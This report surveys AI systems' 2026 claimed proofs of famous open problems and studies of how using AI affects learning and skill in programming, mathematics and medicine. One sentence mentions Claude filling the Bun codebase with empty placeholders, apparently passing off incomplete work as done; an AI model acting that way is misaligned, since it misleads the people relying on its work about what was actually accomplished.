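On 21 September OpenAI announced, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI also introduced a group of independent mathematicians to advise it on releasing such results. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 results. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each result answers a different one, OpenAI published answers to roughly one in eleven.

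The manuscripts include claimed advances on three of the five Millennium problems that were still open, among them the Riemann hypothesis. The Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that the Riemann result would have earned a human an immediate Fields Medal. Within days of the release, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI had withdrawn three other papers over an elementary error and amended several more because mistakes had invalidated their results.

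OpenAI said it had Lean proofs for about 300 of the main results. For those, experts mainly have to check that the formal statement matches the one in the manuscript. The other results need ordinary refereeing, which Lee notes can take years for a long technical paper. The advisory group had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models, but OpenAI replied that it needed to continue to develop its tools.

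On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One extends the proof of the Kakeya conjecture to every dimension. The conjecture is that a set in n-dimensional space containing a line segment of length one in every direction must have dimension n, even if its volume is zero. Mathematicians had already proved this for up to three dimensions.

Another result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns problems with n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. A computer can find out whether some combination of choices satisfies every condition by trying all 2ⁿ combinations. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis holds that for some fixed δ above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. If it is false, then for every δ above zero, however small, some method takes only about 2^(δn) steps.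 Computer scientists would then have to revisit their arguments, based on the hypothesis, that many other problems have no fast solution. OpenAI published the model's work on Kakeya and this hypothesis, and at the end of October experts were only beginning to study it.

The third announcement concerned Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists. It gave its 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private while they checked it.

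On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied and released about a million lines of Lean code, although its members did not claim to understand the whole proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. On 25 November it released everything else that OpenAI had sent, marking this material as unassessed. In their statement that day, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

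Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, disputes how much this achieves. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he points out that the official problem excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also establishes properties of the result. A proof of weak existence builds a series of approximate theories and shows that some of them approach a limit, but doesn't show enough about that limit. Woit argues that OpenAI has proved only weak existence, so it has not solved the existence half of the prize problem. The committee's tests do not directly address his objection, because a construction can satisfy a reasonable definition of Yang–Mills theory and still not meet the prize's conditions. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* he also rejects OpenAI's claim to have constructed a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles, because the construction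 lacks the Higgs field that the Standard Model requires. The committee has not finished assessing that part.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest claim so far came from Alpöge on 20 November. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which for suitable numbers s is the infinite sum

$$\zeta(s)=\frac{1}{1^s}+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\cdots$$

Riemann extended the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and conjectured that the points where it equals zero, apart from a well-understood family, all have real part ½. The positions of these points determine how evenly prime numbers spread along the number line. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume he was right.

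Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library of 17 million lines instead of a conventional paper. He says he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also says he announced the proof before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

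The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that dozens of people had compiled the library, that several independent checkers had accepted the proof, and that it proves exactly mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis. They expressed full confidence in the proof. According to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately confirmed it, including a generalised version for a wider family of functions.

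The Clay Institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a prize. According to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC in early December that the rules predate AI, and the institute had not decided who could receive the money.

### What mathematicians still do

Jiang and colleagues describe mathematical research as choosing questions, developing definitions and conjectures, finding arguments, and communicating results so that others can assess and build on them. The results of 2026 show that AI can find arguments for some of the hardest questions people have posed and write those arguments out in full. AI systems have also taken over much of formalisation. Claude recently completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) reports that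 Kevin Buzzard began a multi-year project to formalise the theorem in 2024.

People chose and precisely stated the questions behind these results, and often supplied much of the method. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He thinks a proof of the mass gap is probably far off, because there is no comparable body of work to build on.

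AI helps people find new questions. In 2017, Yang-Hui He trained a neural network to predict properties of Calabi–Yau manifolds, geometric shapes that matter in string theory. These properties normally take a long calculation, but the network quickly became more than 90% accurate at predicting them. A pattern like that can suggest a conjecture, but a mathematician still has to decide whether it is worth pursuing and state it precisely. Agents working on a long proof also invent intermediate statements, which is a smaller version of the same skill. None of the releases shows an AI system developing a new theory that mathematicians then adopted.

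People also did the checking that Lean cannot do. The physicists noticed that the first Yang–Mills theorem was too weak, and they reported that OpenAI's proof did not properly credit the earlier work behind it. The Lean community compared Alpöge's theorem with the accepted statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Someone without expertise in the subject could run the software but not reliably make these judgements.

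Nobody has figures on how much of an ordinary mathematician's work AI now does, comparable to those on AI-written code. Headline results do not show this, since they come mainly from two companies with enormous computing resources. Individual accounts vary. The British mathematician Marcus du Sautoy says AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, according to Vedomosti (2026), citing the Financial Times. Dongryul Kim, a postdoctoral researcher in London, found in October that one of OpenAI's proofs bore directly on his research. The proof simplified his work, but he does not know whether anyone understands it.

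## Do people who learn with an AI still acquire the skill?

The physicists who noticed that OpenAI's first Yang–Mills theorem was too weak learned their subject before an AI could do the work for them. So did Sumner, who caught Claude filling Bun with empty placeholders. People who start now can have an AI do the work from their first exercise. To measure the effect on learning, researchers usually run trials that compare people with and without an AI on a task, then on a test that everyone takes without one.

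In most of these trials, learners with AI did at least as well on the task as those without it, but no better, and often worse, on the later test. The trials were short, and many were small. They measured how well people find faults, read and recall code, and solve set problems, but not how well they write a specification or judge whether a claim is plausible.

### Learning a new programming library

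For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program keeps several jobs going at once, for instance by serving other users while it waits for a database to reply. After a warm-up, participants had up to 35 minutes to write two things: a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, had a GPT-4o chat assistant beside the editor that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request.

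All 52 then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered the concepts behind Trio, reading code, and debugging. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code so that syntax errors would not affect the scores. The trial therefore gives no evidence about whether participants could write a solution unaided.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who had to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Online studies without such a check may be comparing AI users with other AI users.

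In the main study, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The "17%" in the paper is therefore a gap in percentage points, and the AI group's average was about a quarter lower than the other group's. The figures are slightly inconsistent, because the paper also gives the gap as 4.15 of the 27 points, which is about 15%.

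Shen and Tamkin express the size of the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation s, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

$$d=\frac{\bar x_{\text{no AI}}-\bar x_{\text{AI}}}{s}=0.738 .$$

A gap of 4.15 points then implies an s of about 5.6 points, or 21% of the quiz. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI scored higher than about 77% of the AI group. With only 26 people per group, the estimate is very uncertain, and a rough 95% interval for d runs from 0.2 to 1.3, or from a slight loss to a very large one.

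The AI group gained little in exchange. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. The time saved was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, since both groups read code during the tasks but people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them. This explanation is plausible, but they had not preregistered the breakdown by question type, and each type had only a few questions.

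Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Experienced programmers can therefore also learn less of a new skill when they use AI, as Fan's account of skill formation would predict.

Participants took the quiz minutes after the tasks. Shen and Tamkin had told them to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged delegation. They expect, but did not test, that agents would cause a larger loss than their chat assistant, since composing a question requires at least some thought about the problem.

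### Six ways of using the same assistant

Results varied widely within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the participants who used AI into six patterns.

| Pattern | What participants did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative AI debugging | Had the AI repeatedly check or repair their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Asked a question or two, then delegated all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
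| AI delegation | Asked for the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Took the AI's code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who delegated the coding to AI and people who generated code first and asked about it afterwards worked the same way until the code was in place. The second group then asked a few follow-up questions and scored 86%, while the first group scored 39%. This difference does not establish that anyone can use AI to write code and lose nothing as long as they ask about it afterwards.

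The data cannot show that the way people used the assistant caused their scores. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned people to have the assistant or not, but each person chose how to use it. Someone who already half understands asynchronous programming knows which conceptual questions to ask, and would probably have scored well without asking them. Someone who is lost repeatedly asks the AI to repair the code, takes 31 minutes and scores badly. In both cases, what the person already knew could explain both how they used the AI and how they scored. Anthropic also states in its summary that the analysis does not establish a causal link.

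The small groups are a second problem. Weighted by group size, the twelve people in the three low-scoring patterns averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the high-scoring patterns about 69%. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 21 points, ranking people by score and splitting the list in half would give averages of about 33% and 67%. The patterns therefore divide people about as sharply as the scores themselves do. A rule drawn up after seeing the data that fits 24 people this well will probably fit the next 24 less well.

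For the same reason, the 69% is not evidence that careful AI users match people who work without AI. The comparison is between the better half of one group and the whole of the other. A fair test would randomly assign some people to ask only for explanations and others to ask only for code.

### Remembering and reading code

Programmers have usually come to know a piece of code by writing it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) tested how much students remember when ChatGPT helps them write it. Students at or near the end of their first computer science course had 30 minutes to solve three short problems in C. One group used ChatGPT and the other used Google with its AI features disabled. Afterwards the students answered ten open questions without seeing their code, and again 48 hours later. Some questions were about general programming concepts, and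 others were about the details of the student's own solution. The analysis covers 55 students.

| Measure | With ChatGPT | With web search only |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming problems | 89% | 69% |
| Average time on the problems | 16.4 min | 24.1 min |
| Recall quiz, straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall quiz, 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Recalled a line of their code accurately, straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
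| Could not recall any line, 48 hours later | 41% | 4% |
| Share of the submitted code they considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The ChatGPT group handed in better programs but remembered less about them. The gap in recall was there by the end of the session and stayed about the same afterwards, so the ChatGPT group seems to have taken in less to begin with and then forgotten at about the same rate as the other group.

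Part of the explanation may be that the ChatGPT group spent about eight minutes less on the problems. Bergh and Vassar consider this a possible cause but did not test it. It is unlikely to be the only cause, since the two groups in the Trio trial spent nearly the same time and still scored differently.

Recall is also only a rough guide to skill. A programmer may forget the code of a function written last week and still be able to write it again easily, and the quiz did not ask anyone to write a new program. Not every study finds a loss. Bergh and Vassar describe an earlier study of novices learning Python in which AI improved the code but made no significant difference to what students retained, either immediately or a week later.

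Professional programmers spend much of their time changing code that other people wrote, so they have to read it first. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two features to an unfamiliar sports web application of 3,818 lines, the first without GitHub Copilot and the second with it. After each feature, the students answered questions about the code, such as what would happen if somebody removed a particular block.

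With Copilot, the students finished the first step in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores were 48% with Copilot and 52% without it, not a significant difference. One student passed all 13 tests by copying Copilot's first solution, then scored 5 out of 15 on the questions.

Scores varied by about 20 percentage points among students, so a trial with only 15 people could easily miss a true drop of ten points. The order of the tasks also complicates the comparison. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when they began the second feature. That should have raised their comprehension scores with Copilot, and Qiao and colleagues note that it did not, but the students may also have been tired by then.

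Qiao and colleagues also compared the eight students who understood the code best with the other seven. While using Copilot, the stronger group looked back over code they had just written 10.8 times on average, and the weaker group 2.3 times. The stronger group spent 8% of the session reading Copilot's responses, and the weaker group 24%. This fits the idea that checking builds understanding, but students who understand code better may be more inclined to check it.

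Andleeb, Kantorski and Carver (2025), in *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming*, used a design that should handle differences between students better. They studied 27 beginners in two sections of a C course. One section used ChatGPT for an assignment on functions, and the other used it for an assignment on structures, which group related values under one name. Because each section worked both with and without ChatGPT, a stronger section could not by itself produce a consistent advantage for AI. Students finished much faster with ChatGPT, taking 8 minutes rather than 40 on functions and 14 rather than 32 on structures.

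The results on concepts were mixed, and the paper reports them inconsistently. According to the abstract, ChatGPT users understood functions less well, but in the table of answers they have more correct answers than the other section, 40 to 34. That lead comes from a single question, which twelve of them and nobody in the other section got right. The overall difference was not significant. On structures, ChatGPT users did slightly better, and the difference was just within the usual threshold for significance.

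The students had also chosen their own sections. Before the functions assignment, 92% of the ChatGPT section already had the right idea of what a function is, compared with 20% of the other section. For the structures assignment, Andleeb and colleagues write that ChatGPT improved code quality, yet their table shows lower scores with ChatGPT in most categories. The study is weak evidence for either side until someone resolves these contradictions.

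### Solving problems without help

The clearest evidence on producing solutions comes from a randomised trial in mathematics with about a thousand high-school students in Turkey (Bastani and colleagues, 2025, summarised by Fan). Students who practised with plain GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but then 17% worse on an exam that everyone took unaided. This 17% is a relative loss, unlike the 17 points in the Trio trial. If the students without AI had averaged 60 marks, the others would have averaged about 50.

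A third group used the same model, instructed to give teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. These students did 127% better in practice, with no detectable loss or gain in the exam. Since the model was the same, the difference between the two AI groups must come from how it responded. Fan says only that this suggests design can reduce the harm, because failing to detect a loss does not prove that there was none. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have greatly overestimated what these students had learned.

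Few studies cover proof writing at university. *LeanTutor* (2026), which describes a proof tutor, notes that few LLM tutors for proofs exist yet. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 148 students in a discrete mathematics course that teaches proof writing at a large American university. The trial tested a system called GPTutor, which had two parts. A chatbot running GPT-4o answered questions with partial hints and questions of its own. A proof-review tool commented on proofs that students had already written and highlighted the passages with problems.

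A random half of the students got GPTutor after the first midterm, and the rest got it after the second. While only the first group had it, their homework scores were 2.7 points higher, after allowing for earlier homework. On the second midterm, which they took without AI, they scored 2.3 points lower than the other group, but the difference was not significant. A rough 95% interval runs from about 5 points lower to less than one point higher. By the third midterm both groups had used the system, and their scores again did not differ significantly.

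Outside exams, students in both groups could also use any other tool. The trial therefore compares GPTutor with whatever students would otherwise have used, possibly including ordinary chatbots, and cannot measure how AI as a whole affected their proof writing.

Within the course, students who sent the chatbot more messages did worse on the third midterm. Each extra hundred messages was associated with a score about 3 points lower, even after Chen and colleagues controlled for the previous exam and for confidence. They found no such link for the proof-review tool. They warn that the chatbot result may arise because struggling students turn to the chatbot more.

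### When AI users learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite of the Trio result. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, and about 70% of those did. In an unaided test immediately afterwards, the students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders also rated their new, unaided essays higher.

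Two features of the experiment may explain the result. All students had the same amount of time, and those with AI spent a little less of it writing and a little more reading and searching. In Bergh and Vassar's study, the AI saved time and students left the task earlier. The subject matter also differed. An essay on carbon capture mainly requires facts and explanations, which a chatbot can supply. Debugging requires a procedure that people learn partly by doing it wrong, so the result may not carry over to code or proofs.

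The chat logs again show different types of use. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the AI users as working with the AI, mostly to have concepts explained, and 9% as having the AI do the work. In the first session, the students who had the AI do the work handed in better essays than students without AI, but a week later they had lost that advantage. That group can have had only about seven people, and they too had chosen how to use the AI.

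Prior knowledge may affect who benefits. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. The seniors may have known enough to learn from the drafts. If the same holds in programming, beginners, who most need to form the skill, would gain least from watching an AI use it.

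None of these trials followed learners for more than a few months. Evidence over years comes from records of practice. For example, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) examines the history of 10,419 users of a programming-contest site.

### Hints, feedback and agents that teach

The trials suggest that a learner has to keep doing some of the work, and designers have tried several ways to ensure this. The simplest is to have the AI withhold the answer. Trials by Liu and colleagues (2026), with 1,222 participants, fit this approach. Fan reports that AI improved immediate performance but harmed later performance without AI, and that the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Because participants chose what to ask for, Bastani's comparison of two versions of the same model is stronger evidence for hints.

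A hint has to be specific enough to use. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) with 329 students, some of whom got direct comments on what to improve and some only prompts to reflect. Direct comments roughly tripled the odds that students revised their work, and a mixture of the two worked best. In a proof, "is every step justified?" may leave a beginner stuck, while "you have assumed that m is even, but that isn't one of the theorem's hypotheses" identifies the error and leaves the student to fix it.

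Chen and colleagues checked 80 conversations and found that their chatbot withheld the answer in every one, but some students kept pressing it for solutions. Withholding answers also achieves little if students can get them from another tool. The proof-review tool avoids part of this problem because students must make an attempt first and cannot converse with it. But everyone who got the proof-review tool also got the chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the proof-review tool would teach more by itself.

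Another approach is to have learners build something that runs. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 learners to an ordinary LLM, an LLM acting as a teacher, or its own system, which combined the same model with a workbench for writing, running and debugging code. The workbench group improved most between tests given before and after training, both among learners who started with less knowledge and among those who started with more. All three groups used AI, so the trial doesn't show whether any of them learned more than they would have without it.

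Programmers at work want finished code and have no teacher to insist that they attempt it themselves. In *Agents That Teach*, Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026) propose to restore learning on the job without slowing the work. They argue that programmers used to learn incidentally by searching for answers, comparing options and writing the fix themselves, and that agents now remove those opportunities. Their prototype, SHIELD, works alongside a coding agent in the programmer's editor.

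SHIELD has the coding agent record each change, the reasons for it, the alternatives it considered and how confident it was. A second agent identifies the concepts involved and compares them with a map of what the programmer already knows, which can start from code the programmer wrote without AI. If a concept seems new, complex enough and useful elsewhere, SHIELD adds a question about it to a queue that the programmer can open at any time. It assesses the answer and, if there is a gap, writes a short lesson. It then asks a final question to check whether the lesson worked and updates the map with the result.

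Mehra and colleagues illustrate this with a payment system that resends messages when delivery fails. The coding agent replaces a fixed waiting time with exponential backoff and jitter, so the sender waits longer after each failure (perhaps one second, then two, four and eight), plus a small random delay that keeps thousands of senders from retrying at once. SHIELD then prompts the programmer to explain the main idea behind the change. Someone who can explain it could recognise the same problem in another system, even though the agent wrote the code.

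No one has yet tested whether programmers learn anything from SHIELD. The only evidence Mehra and colleagues report is promising feedback from inside Accenture, the consulting firm where they work. Programmers can answer SHIELD's questions when they choose, which protects their concentration but also means they may never answer them. A programmer whose manager wants twice as many pull requests has little reason to open the queue of questions.

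### Proof assistants as teaching tools

In mathematics, a proof assistant could give feedback without revealing the answer. It immediately rejects invalid steps and requires students to state their assumptions exactly. A student who tries to prove that m + n is even without using the definition of "even" will soon get stuck in Lean, but on paper the gap could go unnoticed until a grader finds it.

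Students who use a proof assistant have to learn a strict and unfamiliar language as well as how to prove things. According to *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026), Verbose Lean and Waterproof reduce this extra work by letting students write in a style closer to a proof on paper. *LeanTutor* uses an LLM for the conversation and a proof assistant for the reasoning, because LLM tutors sometimes give away the whole answer, explain a correct answer wrongly or miss a student's mistake.

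A proof assistant such as Lean cannot detect whether a student or an LLM wrote a proof. Lecturers who grade with Lean alone would therefore learn that the proofs are right, but not whether their students could have found them.

Kambhamettu and colleagues use Lean to help students read proofs. In their system an LLM translates a written proof into Lean while keeping the same steps, and Lean runs those steps on a number that the reader picks. One of their examples is the theorem that x² − 1 is never prime when x is a whole number greater than 2. It holds because

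$$x^2-1=(x-1)(x+1),$$

and both factors are greater than 1. A reader can move a slider down to x = 2, where the factors are 1 and 3 and the product is 3, a prime number. The interface marks the step that fails, so the reader sees why the theorem excludes 2. The values come from running the Lean proof, so the reader does not have to trust an LLM's arithmetic.

In an experiment, 16 computer science students each studied one pair of theorems with the interactive proofs and another pair with an ordinary written proof and the chatbot Gemini, then answered questions from memory. Their answers averaged 2.59 out of 3 for correctness with the interactive proofs and 1.67 with the chatbot. An instructor who did not know which tool students had used preferred proof descriptions from students who had used the interactive proofs in 77.5% of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90% for the other.

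One question shows the difference in understanding. Students had studied a proof that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. If p stands for n(n + 3), the two middle factors multiply to p + 2, so the expression becomes

$$p(p+2)+1=(p+1)^2 .$$

The question was how the theorem might generalise. A typical student who had used the interactive proof answered correctly that the numbers could be further apart if the added constant changed to match. With a spacing of 2, for example, 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 = 121, which is 11². A typical student who had used the chatbot kept the "+1", which works only for consecutive numbers.

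The interactive proofs did not help with every task. Students did about equally well after either tool when they had to put the scrambled steps of a proof back in order. In earlier research, students liked "e-Proofs", videos that highlighted how each line of a proof depended on others, but their measured comprehension did not improve. The 2026 study used only four short proofs, and the system needed several attempts to produce a usable version of one of them. It tested students immediately after they had read the proofs and did not ask them to write one of their own.

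## Do skills fade over years of use?

The trials of people learning with an AI tested skills that participants were only beginning to acquire, so they cannot show whether skilled programmers or mathematicians get worse after years of delegating. That would require comparing people's unaided performance before they used AI with their unaided performance after years of use, which no study of programmers or mathematicians seems to have done. The closest evidence comes from the records of competitive programmers and from professions that automated part of their work earlier.

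### Eight years of programming practice

Codeforces is a website where programmers practise on self-contained problems and compete in rated contests several times a week. Yao used its records to follow 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025, a period that spans the first release of GitHub Copilot in June 2021 and of ChatGPT in November 2022. Practice does not affect a user's rating. Contests do, through a version of the Elo system from chess, in which a rating rises when someone does better than expected against the opponents they faced. In standard Elo, a player who leads an opponent by d points has an expected score of

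$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}} ,$$

so a lead of 100 points gives 64%. Codeforces modifies the system, so the formula is only a rough guide there.

The site logs every submission but not the tools people used, so Yao inferred AI use from how they practised. Someone working without AI usually submits a program, learns that it failed, looks for the bug and tries again. Someone who pastes in a model's solution often passes the first time, but if it fails, they may not be able to repair code they did not write. Yao measured three habits: how often users solved a problem on the first attempt, how many attempts they needed per solved problem, and how often they retried within thirty minutes of a failure. Yao then added the three measures with nearly equal weights to give each user a score for AI-style practice.

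Strong programmers might also pass the first time without AI, but the score does not simply measure skill. In data from before ChatGPT, Yao found that higher-rated users scored slightly lower, because they tended to attempt harder problems.

It is less clear that the score measures AI use. People who entered rated contests after Copilot's release shifted towards AI-style practice, compared with people who had entered by 2018. Their share of problems solved on the first attempt rose by about 6 percentage points more. But habits did not change abruptly when either tool came out, and people who entered between 2019 and mid-2021 looked much the same as the later entrants at the same stage of their careers. The later entrants also had no lead on the easiest problems, where an AI was most likely to be right, and their largest lead was on fairly hard ones. Yao accepts that AI alone does not explain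 the shift.

Yao's main comparison covers the 6,690 users who kept practising after ChatGPT's release. Comparing their average ratings before and after the release, Yao found that the average user gained about 300 points. Yao then separated out users who had appeared on the rosters of two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school students. Among the 5,283 users on neither roster, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a gain about 18 points smaller, after controlling for earlier rating. That difference is about 6% of the average gain, and in standard Elo it would lower a player's chance of winning an even match from 50% to about 47%.

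Among the 1,407 users on a roster, the same difference in score went with a gain about 4 points smaller. The 95% interval runs from 16 points smaller to 9 points larger, so the data are compatible with no link or with one nearly as strong as in the other group. The gap between the two groups was barely statistically significant.

Splitting users by when they entered rated contests makes the pattern sharper. The table converts Yao's estimates to the rating change associated with a score one standard deviation higher.

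| Entered rated contests | Not on an elite roster | On an elite roster |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | −6 | −4 |
| 2019 to June 2021 | −16 | 0 |
| After Copilot's release, to 2024 | −34 | +20 |

Only the −16 and the −34 differ significantly from zero. The +20 comes from about 260 people and could easily be chance. Still, the link is weakest among people who trained before these tools existed and strongest among those who always trained with them, as one would expect if AI affected how skills form.

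These results don't show that anyone got worse. Yao uses "erosion" to mean that skill grew more slowly than it would have, and a typical user with a high score still gained rating. The ratings are also relative, so they would not reveal a decline that everyone shared. When Yao measured how much each user's habits had changed, instead of how AI-like they were, the link with rating gains disappeared in both groups. Perhaps users who practise in this style differ from the others in some way that was already slowing their progress.

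### Contests without AI

Another weakness of Codeforces ratings as a measure of unaided skill is that nobody supervises the contests. The site banned AI during them in September 2024 but cannot check whether contestants comply. The ICPC and IOI finals take place in person under supervision. Their rules do not mention AI, but they effectively ban it by prohibiting personal devices and outside communication. The contestants are highly motivated and have practised for years, so the finals are about as good a test of unaided programming as anyone runs regularly.

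At ICPC, three students from one university compete as a team, and their score is the number of problems they solve. For 444 contestants, Yao compared scores from 2023 to 2025 with how far each contestant's practice had moved towards the AI style since before ChatGPT. Among the 67 who had entered rated contests after Copilot's release, those whose practice had shifted more tended to score higher, the opposite of the pattern among ordinary Codeforces users. Compared with contestants who had entered by 2018, the advantage was about 0.16 problems per standard deviation of shift, and the average score was 4.8 problems.

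This result is fragile. The link within the group of 67 narrowly missed significance on its own. It differed significantly from the link among earlier entrants in Yao's main analysis, but not when he relaxed the practice requirement for including contestants or used a more conservative error estimate. Three teammates also share each score, so it is only weak evidence about any one of them. The IOI results point in the same direction but are too noisy to add much. Yao claims only that the sign is positive.

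Contest scores also measure only how well someone can produce a solution and find their own mistakes under time pressure. They leave out other parts of a programmer's job, such as reading a colleague's half-million lines of code, writing a specification or noticing that a plausible change will break something elsewhere.

### Screening and its rivals

Yao explains the opposite results by screening. In his model, a person's unaided skill z depends on effort e and AI use a,

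$$z=L(e,a),\qquad L(0,a)=0 ,$$

and AI makes each hour of effort more productive. A simple function with these properties is L = e(1 + a). Someone who puts in 2 units of effort and 1 unit of AI use ends up with a skill of 4, compared with 2 without the AI. Someone who uses just as much AI but makes no effort ends up with 0. Both may leave the same trail of first-attempt solutions on Codeforces.

The qualifying rounds for ICPC and IOI admit only people with enough unaided skill. According to Yao, this removes most people who delegate to AI, so heavier AI use among the remaining contestants mostly means more productive practice. The open site includes both kinds of user, and those who delegate lower the average.

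Yao's explanation fits the data, but it depends on two assumptions he did not observe: that AI makes effort more productive, and that AI use without effort builds no skill. He also did not observe who delegated, and he can't tell whether the contests motivate people to practise properly or only select those who would have done so anyway. Adding AI-free exams elsewhere could improve skills if the contests motivate people, but if they only select, such exams would reveal who has the skill without helping anyone acquire it.

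The lack of a link among elite contestants could have other explanations. They have coaches, teammates and selected problem sets, which might protect their progress however they practise. Also, 43% of them practised too little after ChatGPT's release to be included in the sample, compared with 34% of the others. When Yao loosened that requirement as far as possible, AI-style practice was associated with significantly smaller gains among elite contestants too. A worst-case correction for these exclusions shrinks the gap between the groups almost to zero. Yao calls the gap suggestive.

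His strongest reply is that each rival explanation accounts for only part of the pattern. Coaching, for example, does not obviously explain why contestants who shifted further towards AI-style practice did better at ICPC. But this reply depends on the ICPC result, the least certain of the three. The study is reasonable evidence that some programmers who practise in an AI-like way improve a little more slowly over several years, but weak evidence about the cause.

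### Doctors, accountants and pilots

Most evidence that people have lost a skill they already had comes from outside programming, and the best-known case is from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark suspected adenomas on the live video. The 19 doctors, who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, used the system for some examinations but not others.

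*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports how often the doctors found at least one adenoma in examinations without AI. The rate was 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI system was introduced and 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study had no comparison group, so something else may have changed at the same time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects the published objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The doctors also did not find significantly fewer adenomas per examination or significantly fewer advanced growths, which would be odd if their skill had declined.

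*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested the question more directly. This Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI detection system, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

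| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

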